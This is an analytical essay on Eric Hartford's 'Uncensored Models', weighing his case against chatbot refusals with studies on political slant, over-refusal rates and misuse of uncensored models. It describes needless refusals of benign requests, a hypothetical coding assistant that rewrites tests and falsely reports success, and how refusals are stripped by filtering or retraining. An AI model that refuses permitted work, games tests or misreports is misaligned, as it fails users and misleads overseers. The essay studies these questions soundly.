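# Eric Hartford's 2023 essay "Uncensored Models" and its case for AI that follows its user's values

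## What the essay says and what it means by "alignment"

Eric Hartford's *Uncensored Models* is a blog essay defending chatbots that seldom refuse requests and explaining how to make them. Hartford, a software engineer formerly at Microsoft, built one such chatbot, WizardLM-Uncensored, and later made a series called Dolphin. Roughly half of the essay is argument and the rest is a technical tutorial. The blog's feed dates the post to 15 May 2023, and the page is now labeled "Updated".

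### How small chatbots came to refuse

A large language model begins as a base model, which has learned only to continue text. If it is given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions of the same sort. Developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on example requests with answers. The result is called an instruct model, and the best known is ChatGPT, which OpenAI opened to the public in November 2022. OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, on its own servers. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run the model at home and alter it.

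In early 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of base models that hobbyists could run and retrain on hardware available to them, though the licence ruled out commercial use. That March, Hartford wrote that he wanted the most powerful AI he could customise and run on his new graphics card, and that LLaMA was the answer. But LLaMA did not behave like an assistant, and the cheap way to make it do so was to train it on answers from OpenAI's models. *WizardLM* (2023), the paper behind the chatbot that Hartford later altered, describes three projects of this kind. Stanford researchers trained Alpaca on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had written. Vicuna's makers used 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. The WizardLM team had ChatGPT write new requests as well as the answers, built up a set of 250,000, and trained on a sample of 70,000.

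According to Hartford, the open chatbots refuse requests because their training examples include ChatGPT's refusals, which often give a moral or legal reason. The new model learns from these when to refuse and how to word it, and so picks up OpenAI's choices, in his phrase, "like a big brother teaching little brother". His remedy is to leave refusals and biased answers out of the examples and then train as before. The result is an uncensored model, meaning an instruct model that refuses little.

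Research from around the same time supports the general mechanism. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) reports that training an open model on a stronger model's answers improves its style, persona and readiness to follow instructions, but does much less for its factual accuracy or coding. Refusing is a matter of style, so it should also transfer more easily than knowledge.

Hartford seems to be right that training on ChatGPT's answers taught LLaMA-based chat models to moralize and accounts for much of how often they refuse, but wrong if he means that LLaMA had no tendency to refuse before that training. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested three base models and a chat version of each on 100 harmful requests. The base models refused 48% on average and the chat versions 90%. One of the base models, a LLaMA whose training text predates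 ChatGPT, refused about half of the requests, so it can hardly have learned to refuse from ChatGPT. Its refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna, the same LLaMA after training on ChatGPT conversations, gave long moralistic explanations. The exact rates deserve little weight, since small changes to the prompt alter them and the LLaMA base model sometimes only repeated the question. An uncensored model may therefore still refuse some requests.

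### The spy puzzle

Hartford quotes one refusal from the WizardLM training examples in full. In the request, the assistant is a spy who must get the message "MEET ME TONIGHT" to a partner without alerting any nearby AI systems. The message must go into the last letter of each of five supplied quotations about success. ChatGPT replied that it could not assist in illegal or unethical activities, "including espionage".

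The request is harmless. The spy is a pretext for a word game that could come from a children's puzzle book. The task is also impossible as set, because the message has 13 letters and there are only five quotations, which end in s, d, l, t and e. Of those letters, only t and e occur in the message. A useful answer would have pointed this out and might have offered to look for 13 quotations with the right endings.

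*Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two families of refusal. "Should not" refusals rest on grounds such as law, privacy or explicit content. "Cannot" refusals cover tasks beyond the model's abilities or knowledge, and also requests with an invalid premise, such as a contradiction. The model gave a "should not" refusal to the puzzle when a "cannot" refusal was appropriate. Hartford does not discuss this difference, but it matters for his remedy. Removing every refusal from the training examples would eliminate the lecture on espionage, but it may also remove honest replies that a thing can't be done, which help to keep a model from inventing answers.

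The *WizardLM* team produced its requests by having ChatGPT rewrite simple ones into harder ones over four rounds, so ChatGPT very probably wrote the espionage puzzle that it then refused. The team also removed rewritten requests whose answers were under 80 words and contained "sorry", because it took such answers as a sign that the model was struggling. The reply to the espionage puzzle is short but contains no apology, so it stayed in. Probably no one at OpenAI or on the WizardLM team ever decided that a chatbot should decline word puzzles about espionage.

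### Four reasons and a large concession

The argumentative half of the essay explains what a model is, then what an uncensored one is, and then gives a numbered list of four reasons why uncensored models should exist:

1. People differ in culture, politics and religion, so every group deserves its own model, and there is no single correct alignment.
2. Refusals get in the way of legitimate uses, among them novels with evil characters, erotic roleplay and plain curiosity about how a bomb works.
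3. An AI running on someone's own computer should do what that person wants, as a toaster or a car does.
4. Anyone who wants to add a chosen set of values to a model must start from an instruct model that has none built in.

Hartford calls the arrangement in the fourth reason "composable alignment," meaning that values sit in a separate layer that people can swap for another.

Hartford concedes a lot before he gets to the toaster. He writes that OpenAI's alignment is "actually pretty good" for general purposes. He calls it "unarguably a good thing" that popular public chatbots resist controversial and dangerous questions, and says that spreading instructions for bombs and methamphetamine "is not a worthy goal". He also accepts that refusals protect the company behind a service. He ends by telling readers that they are responsible for whatever they do with a model's output.

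These concessions narrow the dispute, because Hartford accepts a chatbot that refuses, provided that the right party made it refuse. He later told 404 Media, for *Andreessen Horowitz Funds 'Uncensored' AI*, "I do not oppose alignment", and said he wanted it "in the hands of the service providers". A service provider here is a host, someone who runs a model for others to use, as distinct from the model's maker and its users. Hartford gave the same purpose when describing one of his models, QuixiAI's *WizardLM-13B-Uncensored*, saying he had removed the moralising answers so that alignment "of any sort" could be added separately. Some of this thinking is older than the essay. In a March 2023 list of the parts of a ChatGPT clone, Hartford listed content moderation separately from the tools for training and aligning the model.

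Hartford's concession is in some tension with his second reason. He thinks it is wrong for a public service to give out bomb instructions but fine for a curious person to get them from a model at home. These views are consistent only if the setting makes the difference, and he publishes his models as files that anyone can run without a hosting service.

### One word, several meanings

Much of the essay depends on the word "alignment", which Hartford uses loosely. He uses it for what stops a model from explaining how to cook methamphetamine, but also for ChatGPT's fit with American popular culture, its obedience to American law and its "liberal and progressive political bias". He credits alignment with giving a company political, legal and public-relations cover. In "composable alignment", the word means whatever values a group might choose for itself. Two days after publication, he asked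 GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for a rebuttal, which defined the term as "ethical guidelines and constraints built into the model". That is a fair summary of his usage, though it omits the political meaning.

These things can occur separately. A model can refuse to write a torture scene without leaning left or right, or have a strong political slant and refuse nothing. A legal answer can still embarrass the company whose model gave it. Evidence on one point therefore does not carry over to another. A survey that found ChatGPT's opinions to be left of centre would support the first of Hartford's reasons, but it would not show whether novelists get the help they need.

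The remedy has the same problem. Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, but bias is not, and a reader commenting under Hartford's essay asked how he could identify biased answers without adding his own bias. The objection seems right, because whoever removes the biased examples must rely on their own idea of what an unbiased answer would be.

Researchers use "alignment" differently. In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (2022), Paul Christiano uses it for the technical problem of building an AI system that tries to do what its designer wants. He is concerned about systems much more capable than a 2023 chatbot, and put the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe, such as human extinction, at around 10–20%. EleutherAI, the open research group that trained two of the base models Hartford lists, describes alignment more broadly on its *Alignment* page, as behaviour "consistent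 with human values and goals".

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to repair a program that fails its tests. The assistant never refuses anything, and in training it was rewarded whenever tests passed. It rewrites the tests until they pass, leaves the fault in the program and reports success. By Hartford's standard the assistant is thoroughly unaligned, since it has no refusals, lectures or politics. It also fails the researchers' standard of alignment, because it pursued a goal that its user did not intend. Removing refusals from the training examples would not fix this. Conversely, an assistant that declines to discuss explosives because its designer wanted it to is, in that respect, aligned in the research sense.

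Hartford's third reason is, if anything, a demand for alignment as researchers understand it, except that the AI would follow its owner's intentions instead of its designer's. The essay *Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?* distinguishes "aimability", which means that an AI system does what its developer, owner or user intends, good or bad, from "goalcraft", which means choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes. Hartford wants aimability for the owner and would leave goalcraft to each group.

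Five months before Hartford's post, Christiano worried that companies were using alignment techniques to make extremely cautious products, and that frustrated users would come to equate alignment with "making AI systems inoffensive". Hartford's usage is close to that, and his group, Quixi AI, has since listed "unalignment" among its interests. Others use the term similarly. *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* applies "model alignment" to technical methods that modify the model itself, chiefly reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and training favours the kind they rate highly. That method can teach a model to follow instructions as well as to refuse them, which is one reason the two senses get confused. Casper, in *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, shared Christiano's fear of a backlash but rejected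 the general idea that work on existential safety is separate from work on present systems.

### What "uncensored" takes for granted

Calling refusals censorship assumes that the model could have given a fuller answer and that someone blocked it who had no right to. The first assumption has some merit. "The information is already in the base model," Hartford told 404 Media, and if it were not, leaving out the refusals would achieve little.

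The second assumption is harder to defend. A company that decides what its own product will write looks more like a publisher rejecting a manuscript than a state banning a book. It silences nobody, and its customers can go elsewhere. One commenter under Christiano's post answered a similar complaint by noting that people with different values can still build products you like. In the same discussion, Christiano thought the talk of AI "censorship" was overstated and that other limits on speech deserved the name more. The argument that customers can go elsewhere is somewhat weaker if only a few companies sell competitive models and all of them are cautious.

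Critics can object to refusals on free-speech grounds without making the accusation. The Future of Free Speech's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2023) compares chatbot makers' policies on hate speech and misinformation with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and finds that they do not match it. The study acknowledges that the covenant does not apply directly to private companies.

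The chatbots that Hartford set out to change picked up their refusals from training data, so neither censorship nor a publisher's product decision describes them well. The publisher comparison works for ChatGPT, because OpenAI chose how it should behave. But OpenAI made no such choice for WizardLM, and WizardLM's own makers had tried to discard some of the answers in which ChatGPT apologised. Hartford could have agreed with Christiano, who wrote that customers, developers and regulators ought to be able to choose the properties of AI systems, instead of leaving them to "technical contingencies of how AI is trained".

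## Should every group have its own model, and do refusals block legitimate uses?

Hartford makes his case for a variety of models in one short paragraph. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Popular chatbots carry the values of one culture and favour one side of its politics.
2. No single set of values is correct for everyone.
3. People may choose their own values.
4. Therefore every group should be able to have a model that reflects its values.

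### Whose values chatbots carry

As evidence of the political slant, Hartford cited Brookings, Fox News, the New York Post and The Decoder. A commenter mocked the choice of Fox News. Better evidence has appeared since, and it mostly supports him on American politics.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring perceived slant in large language models through user evaluation*, asked Americans to judge the political slant of answers from 24 models, made by eight companies, to 30 political questions on subjects such as the death penalty and school vouchers. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people compared anonymised answers head to head and made 180,126 evaluations. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that people saw nearly all the models'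 answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's. Democrats also saw a slant, though a milder one, so the result is hard to attribute to Republican suspicion.

The slant was still there a year later, when Schaul (2026) tested six models for the Washington Post in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and Claude Opus 4.8 in 43%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93%. The Post's limit of 30 words per answer, reported in AInauten's summary of the same title, left little room for two sides, though Gemini usually gave both.

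How far left the models score depends on the test. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss election questionnaire, and all of them scored left of the parliament's midpoint. Barmettler then showed eight leading models the official summaries of 48 real referendums and told them to vote. On the questionnaire, the models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte, but on the referendums they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. The referendum result calls for caution because the votes took place between 2021 and 2026, so the outcomes may have been in some models' training data, and a model that repeats the majority's choice will look centrist. GPT-5.4 matched the outcome in 98% of the votes.

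Hartford's complaint about culture is separate from his complaint about political parties. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. Each model then rated how favourable its own description was. Western models gave more favourable descriptions of figures associated with equality, minorities and human rights. Chinese models prompted in Chinese described Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders more favourably than American models prompted in English did. But Barmettler found that a model's country of origin made no difference on Swiss policy questions, so a maker's influence probably shows more on geopolitical topics such as Hong Kong than on domestic policy such as the minimum wage.

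The premise therefore holds in a modified form, which is that chatbots tend to reflect the place that produced them. In 2023 that place was mostly America, because the open chatbots Hartford knew were trained on ChatGPT's output. By late 2024, Buyl and colleagues could also choose models from China, Russia, France, Germany, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

None of this shows that uncensoring a model would remove its slant. Hartford blames the slant on ChatGPT's answers, but *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports that left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by a factor of 1.66 to 6.29 in every training set examined. These sets include the text base models first learn from, which leaving out ChatGPT's refusals does not change.

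It may even make matters worse. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), researchers altered the internal workings of a base model and its aligned version to push both towards a partisan position. The base model's answers became partisan, while the aligned model's stayed balanced. The experiment used one model and 12 prompts, but it suggests that some of the training Hartford wants to undo keeps a chatbot even-handed.

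### "No one true correct alignment"

Hartford denies that there is one correct alignment. This is different from claiming that no value is better than any other, which he would have trouble defending. If no value were better than another, letting people choose would be no better than imposing OpenAI's choice on them. He also makes a value judgement himself when he says that spreading bomb instructions is not a worthy goal.

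His argument needs only the weaker claim that decent, informed people disagree on many questions and that no company has the standing to settle them for everyone. Two people can agree on every fact about the death penalty and still differ over what a murderer deserves. When Westwood's team asked one of Alibaba's models about it, the model produced an argument for abolition that left out victims' families and deterrence. Many users could reasonably object to that. Hartford also seems right that even if a correct alignment existed, there would be no reason to expect it to be OpenAI's.

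But the weaker claim implies only that several sets of values are acceptable, not that every set is.

### A model for every group

Hartford writes that "every demographic and interest group" deserves its model, which taken literally includes groups organised for violence. He could fairly reply that he meant the groups he names, which are Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims. But then his claim no longer covers "every" group, and someone must decide which groups to exclude because of the harm they might do to others.

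"Deserves" is also ambiguous. It could mean that nobody should stop Muslims from building a chatbot that follows Islamic teaching, and most people would agree with that. It could also mean that somebody owes them one, but Hartford gives no argument for this. His remark that open source is about letting people choose suggests he intends the first meaning.

Members of a group can also disagree about what their model should say. A Catholic and a Baptist are both Christians, but they'd want different answers about the Pope. Whoever builds the Christian model decides which of them to satisfy, so Hartford's complaint about OpenAI can come up again inside each group.

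Another worry is that separate models would harden divisions. Hall told Harrison that they would lower the stakes, since no company would dictate values to everyone, but he also asked whether it is good to have an AI that "only tells you things you already believe". In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, he writes that competing political models could be healthy or could end up as media controlled by billionaires. The worry is plausible and is a reason not to treat separate models as the ideal, but it is a poor reason to forbid them. Partisan newspapers carry the same risk, and few people would ban them for it.

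Making a model that reflects a group's values is harder than the essay implies. Gab, a right-wing social network, advertises the Christian values and conservative principles of its chatbot, Arya. In the Post's test, Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

Training a model on a group's own writing can also change its answers on subjects the writing doesn't cover. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that models trained on politically coded text about narrow subjects, such as economics or musical taste, gave extreme answers on other subjects. Training on right-leaning economics raised a model's score for hard-right views from 0.09 to 0.28, but also raised its score for hard-left views from 0.11 to 0.31. A group that trained a model this way might get one that few of its members think represents their views.

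### Who decides what counts as bias

The reader who asked Hartford how he would recognise a biased answer raised a problem that researchers have not solved. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall let the public decide which answers are biased, but caution that people may see a slant in plain facts. The Decoder says that on some topics in the Post's test, the right-leaning position conflicts with the scientific consensus, so an answer that gave both sides equal weight would be less accurate. Buyl and colleagues doubt that ideological neutrality is possible.

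Officials face the same difficulty. Calvert (2026) reports in *Chilling Political Dissent* that the US Federal Trade Commission asked in July 2026 for comments on a proposed policy against "ideologically motivated distortions" in answers to factual questions. To apply the policy, the commission would need to decide for itself what an undistorted answer looks like.

Hartford could reply that he doesn't need a neutral standard because each group can apply its own. That works for a model with declared values, but not for the uncensored model, which is supposed to have no values and so gives no basis for choosing one group's standard.

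### One model for people who disagree

Serving people with conflicting values, which researchers call pluralistic alignment, does not require separate models. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three approaches. A model can present the range of reasonable answers, take on a particular outlook when asked, or vary its answers in proportion to how common each view is in a population. Hartford's composable alignment is closest to taking on an outlook, except that he would add the outlook by further training.

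At least in politics, recent results are encouraging and show that a model can present the range of answers without being uncensored. When Westwood's team instructed models to be neutral, people saw less slant, rated the answers as better and trusted them more. Gemini's 93% in the Post's test shows that a model can present the range most of the time, even in very short answers.

An imam who wants help with a sermon, though, has little use for a range of views. He needs a model that will work from Islamic beliefs during the task. An ordinary chatbot can do that if its maker allows it, so a separate model is necessary only if the maker doesn't.

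### Villains, erotica and bombs

Hartford's second reason is that refusals obstruct legitimate uses. Some of the refusals he cites are mistakes that better training can correct, such as the refusal of the spy puzzle. Others are deliberate policy and will continue until the model's maker changes its mind.

A chatbot that won't write a murderer's monologue for a novel is probably making a mistake. For the think tank The Future of Free Speech, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) examined eight companies' rules and found that Google forbids violent and sexually explicit uses but says it may make exceptions for artistic, educational or scientific purposes. They considered the clause too vague to show when it applies, so a novelist can't know in advance whether it covers a scene. Hartford is right about this case, because describing a murder harms nobody. A novel rarely needs a working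 poison recipe, and a model can write the scene without one. This addresses the usual objection that people can use fiction as a pretext, for instance by requesting such a recipe on behalf of a character.

Refusals of erotic roleplay more often come from company policy. Google's rule is a general ban with possible exceptions, while xAI warns users in its terms that some features may produce "sexual situations". A company may have good reasons for a ban, such as protecting its reputation or having children among its users, but neither has much force for an adult using a model alone at home. Erotic roleplay is Hartford's best example of a use that would stay blocked even if models had better judgement. Still, the adult only needs a model that permits erotica, and such a model can continue to refuse sexual content about children.

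The bomb example is Hartford's weakest. He writes that curiosity is not illegal and that "the knowledge itself is not illegal", but in Britain, section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to possess, without a reasonable excuse, a document likely to be useful to a terrorist. Even where the knowledge is legal, supplying it may do harm. A chemistry teacher who explains explosives to a student knows something about the student, while a chatbot gives the same answer to everyone who sends the same words and can't tell the curious from the few who mean to build a bomb.

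However, most curiosity can be satisfied without a usable recipe. A model can explain why some compounds release energy so fast, or how investigators trace a bomb, and leave out quantities and assembly. Someone who wants every step only out of interest loses something, but not much compared with the possible harm.

### How often chatbots refuse needlessly

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues also measured refusals. In August and September 2025 they sent 64 lawful but controversial requests to each of eight models. They asked for the arguments behind a position in 24 requests and for a Facebook post promoting one in the other 40. The subjects included reparations for slavery, transgender athletes and the origin of COVID-19. The table shows the share of requests that each model fulfilled, along with results from a smaller February 2024 test if it included a model from the same company.

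| Model | Arguments | Facebook posts | All requests | Company's model in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% | – |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
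| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% | – |

Google and Anthropic roughly doubled their rates. The researchers had expanded the list of requests in between and sent each one only once, so small differences mean little, but these are large. Every American and French model would explain an unpopular position, and nearly all the remaining reluctance was about writing something a user could post. Companies may have a reason for that caution, since a chatbot can produce propaganda in bulk, but the caution also keeps people from getting help with expressing an opinion.

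The strongest recent evidence for Hartford's complaint comes from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. Five were restrictive places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five were permissive places that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The requests were in English and came from Australia. The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones.

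Claude Sonnet 4, for example, wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against the king of Thailand. It refused one request on the grounds that it could not criticise "any head of state" in a way that might endanger people. Gemini 3 Pro refused 1% of requests about permissive places and 30% of those about restrictive ones, sometimes citing Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, which does not bind an Australian.

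The board could not determine the cause. It suggests that the pattern may come from the models' training text, later training or deliberate restrictions, and it warns that the models' own explanations are unreliable. It also tested the models through developer interfaces with the cloud providers' extra filters off, so the consumer apps may behave differently. Even so, a rule against criticising heads of state that makes exceptions for Trump and Charles is probably not a policy anyone thought through. The pattern also fits Hartford's account poorly, because these refusals follow the speech laws of authoritarian governments more closely than American progressive opinion.

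### What the companies have changed

The companies' own documents, quoted by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, show that reducing refusals has become an aim. Meta reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of requests on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3. Google said it had worked to reduce refusals of benign requests. OpenAI introduced "safe completions", a training method that teaches a model to help as much as it safely can instead of refusing outright. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4 answered ambiguous requests with general information more often than its predecessor did.

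These are mostly changes in behaviour, and a company's own tests can miss a problem. The Oversight Board found that Llama 4 Maverick refused none of its requests for criticism in permissive places but 30% in restrictive ones. The written rules on hate speech and disinformation were still broad and vague in 2025, according to Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues. The rules they quote on fiction and sex differ between companies and show no clear loosening over time.

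### Whether this takes an uncensored model

A model doesn't have to be uncensored to allow political speech. The Oversight Board found that Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests for flyers or limericks criticizing a government, whichever government was the target, yet they refused 72% and 73% of requests to justify or depict violence against the same authorities. The other eight models refused more than 90% of those violent requests, so the two models most willing to criticize governments were also the least strict about violence. It may be difficult to make a model more open to political criticism without also loosening its limits on violence.

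Novelists and curious readers likewise need a model with better judgement more than one without refusals. Hartford's argument is strongest where a maker deliberately forbids a lawful use, as with erotica, and where a maker might change its policy. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues warn that, without a durable framework, companies' approach to free expression could shift unpredictably. A downloaded model changes only when its owner alters it, and if it won't write the flyer about the Thai king, the owner can retrain it to do so. That favours open-weight models, which can keep most of their other refusals.

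## Who should decide: the owner, the host or the maker?

Hartford's third reason is that owners should control the models they run: "It's *my* computer, it should do what I want." The full argument is that owners control their tools, and a model running on someone's own computer is that person's tool, so it should answer instead of refusing. Hartford also reminds readers that users are responsible for what they do with the output. Without that condition, the argument would excuse anything an owner did.

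### Toasters, knives and copiers

Hartford's comparison with a toaster, a car, a lighter and a knife is weaker than it seems, because governments regulate most of these things. Drivers need licences, disposable lighters sold in the United States must be child-resistant, and English shops may not sell a kitchen knife to anyone under 18. The published description of Hartford's model *WizardLM-30B-Uncensored* adds a gun to the list, and many countries regulate guns more strictly than any of the other items. His group, Quixi AI, seems comfortable with the comparison, since it lists "The Right to Keep and Bear Computations" among its core values, a reference to the American constitutional right to bear arms.

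Still, most of these rules apply to the people who sell or use a product. A knife cuts whatever its owner chooses, and Hartford can fairly say that governments should treat models the same way. But courts order some drink drivers to fit a device that keeps the car from starting until they pass a breath test, and many colour copiers won't copy banknotes. Few owners resent the copier's limit, because it is narrow and almost nobody has a good reason to copy a banknote. Owning a machine therefore doesn't rule out every refusal, but it counts against refusals as broad as the ones Hartford met in 2023.

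A bigger difference is how much the tool contributes. A knife's owner has to know where to cut and do the cutting. A model can supply the knowledge and do much of the work, which makes it more like a hired assistant. An assistant may refuse a job because it offends their conscience or would hurt somebody else. The appeal to conscience probably doesn't apply to a model, but danger to other people does justify some refusals. It doesn't justify refusals like that of the spy puzzle, which protected nobody.

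Hartford asks why a model should "get to decide for itself" when to answer, but a model's refusals come from its maker's choices or from accidents in the training data. This arguably strengthens his case, since the owner's disagreement is then with a company that has no further part in what happens in the owner's home. It also shows the limits of the ownership argument. Ownership gives people good grounds for altering a model on their own machines. It doesn't oblige a maker to supply a model that never refuses, or justify giving the altered model to strangers. Hartford published his models, so the ownership argument supports only part of what he did.

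Hartford also writes that he doesn't want a model "arguing with me", but an owner is sometimes better off if it does. For example, someone who asks for a schedule for taking two medicines that are dangerous together needs a model that objects.

### Is the user's responsibility enough?

The obvious defense of Hartford's position is that the law can punish misuse without restricting the tool. GPT-4 made this argument in *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, where Hartford asked it first to attack his essay and then to defend it. He expected a more civil discussion than he'd had with his human opponents, whom he accused of "shrill demagoguery".

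GPT-4 produced five points against the essay and five in its defence. The points against it were the risk of misuse, the use of models by extremist groups, the quality of the answers, the lack of accountability and too much faith in a technical fix. Those in its defence were the responsibility of users, free speech, the user's right to judge what is helpful, innovation, and the drawbacks of controlling people in advance.

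Only some of GPT-4's points bear on the ownership argument. The point about accountability does, because it is an objection to the toaster comparison on the grounds that AI can have "far-reaching societal impacts". But cars have those too, so this doesn't explain what is special about a model. A stronger objection would be that a model supplies knowledge and labour. The point about misuse challenges the claim that the user's responsibility is enough, though it came with no evidence of how much misuse there was. The point about extremist groups concerns Hartford's first reason. The complaint about a technical fix doesn't apply to Hartford, since he never says that filtering the training data would settle any ethical question.

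GPT-4's defence relied on the example of driving, which society permits while holding drivers to account if they break the rules. But societies also control driving in advance, by requiring people to pass a test before they drive alone.

Hartford thought both sides had some validity but his own argument was "stronger and, of course, correct". The exchange can't support that conclusion, because GPT-4 wrote arguments for whichever side he requested.

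Punishing misuse works well enough when the police can find the culprit and a court can deal with the damage afterwards, as when a man has a model write a libel and publishes it under his own name. It works badly against anonymous fraudsters in another country, and it comes too late against a bomber. According to the description of WizardLM-30B-Uncensored, users can no more blame the model for what they do with it than they could blame a knife. That's true, but the supplier may also be to blame, as a shopkeeper is when he sells a knife to a child who then hurts someone.

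### Evidence of misuse

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), Lin, Li and colleagues looked for uncensored models behind criminal services. They collected the descriptions of 17,104 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. A classifier labelled 11,598 of them uncensored, based on each model's description and the models and training data it came from. To check the labels, the researchers sent 55 harmful requests to 84 of these models and to 22 ordinary ones. The uncensored models answered 69% of the requests on average, and the ordinary models 23%. For malware requests, the figures were 89% and 30%. Any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as an answer, even a useless one, but two AI graders also rated the uncensored models' replies as much more harmful than the ordinary models' replies.

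The researchers found 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models. Of these, 37 offered sexual or other adult roleplay and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. The researchers also examined 229 applications on GitHub, a software-sharing site, and classed 14 as malicious, all for adult roleplay or storytelling, including a chatbot that imitated Hitler. Among 16,106 listings from three underground forums, 32 were about uncensored models.

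These figures are less alarming than the paper's tone. Lin and colleagues treat adult fiction as a cybercrime, whereas Hartford would call most of it a legitimate use. They also count plain base models as uncensored, including Mistral-7B, which had the most downloads in the study, almost 20 million. And they count services, which gives little indication of how many people were harmed. However, they searched for models only on Hugging Face and could identify the models behind only 65 of 188 candidate web applications, so they probably missed some.

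One of their cases involves Hartford's own Dolphin models. Muah.AI, an erotic roleplay service with more than 14,000 active users, ran on two of them under different names. It reportedly carried roleplay prompts about child sexual abuse. The service banned such prompts and began removing them, but some users got around the rules. Relying on users to act responsibly did little to prevent the prompts, and the host's rules stopped only some of them. A refusal built into the model would have been a further barrier.

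Official evidence from late 2026 concerns open models in general. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen such a rise since September. The agency attributed it largely to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers supply illicit access to models that companies keep on their own servers. In the statement Martin quotes, the agency didn't specify whether the open models were uncensored. It did say that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of what it had seen.

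### What an uncensored model adds

An uncensored model probably gives a malicious person little new knowledge. A search engine already finds much of what such a person might ask about, and the ordinary models that Lin and colleagues tested answered almost a quarter of the harmful requests. WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals in 2023, reportedly ran on GPT-J, a base model that had been on Hugging Face since March 2022, more than a year before Hartford's essay. Of the 52 web applications, 71% also offered ordinary or closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

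Unlike a search engine, a model can do the work as well as supply information. The British agency described AI-driven attacks as fast, thorough and low-cost, but said the tools gave attackers no new capability. In effect, the tools provided cheap labour. A model that never refuses will write as many fraudulent letters as its user requests.

This matters more as models become more capable. WizardLM-30B-Uncensored scored about 13% on GSM8K, a standard test of school mathematics, so in 2023 it would have been little help to a criminal. The comparison with a toaster was more reasonable for that model than for open models that can help break into a company's network. Even now, refusals aren't the main obstacle for attackers, since some use resold access to closed models. But the case for keeping a few refusals gets stronger as open models improve.

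### Values as a separate layer

Hartford's fourth reason rests on the technical premise that composable alignment "must start with an unaligned instruct model". A host can add a layer of values by giving the model standing instructions, running a separate filter over requests and answers, or training a small add-on that changes how the model behaves. The description of WizardLM-30B-Uncensored suggests an add-on.

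Taken strictly, the premise is false. Base models with no refusal training were available well before Hartford wrote, and a developer can teach one to follow instructions and respect certain values at the same time. A developer can also retrain an aligned model. Lin and colleagues tested a sample of models that people had retrained to be uncensored. The retrained models answered 78% of the harmful requests, compared with 21% for the original models. If later training can replace a maker's refusals, those refusals don't stop anyone from building a different model on top of the maker's.

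Probably no one had an unaligned instruct model to start from, either. The uncensored models in the study still refused 31% of the harmful requests, and a Dolphin model that 404 Media asked about suicide first gave a warning and a hotline number. Even a model that refused nothing would have one value built in, because instruct training, by Hartford's own account, teaches a model "to obey the user".

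The weaker claim that a model with few built-in refusals gives a host more choice still holds. A host may need only a written instruction or a filter to add a restriction to a permissive model, but removing one from a strict model usually takes retraining, which may be impossible for a host that only rents access. A clinic that wants frank answers about sex, for example, will have little success with instructions if the maker has trained the model to avoid the subject. A model's old values may also persist after a host adds new ones, as perhaps happened with Gab's conservative chatbot, which still leaned left. But this is an argument for fewer needless refusals, which a maker could accept while keeping a handful of strict ones.

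### One model, two charities

Hartford gave 404 Media an example of how the layers would work. If alignment were up to service providers, he said, Catholic community services could have their AI and so could Planned Parenthood, an American organisation whose clinics provide abortions.

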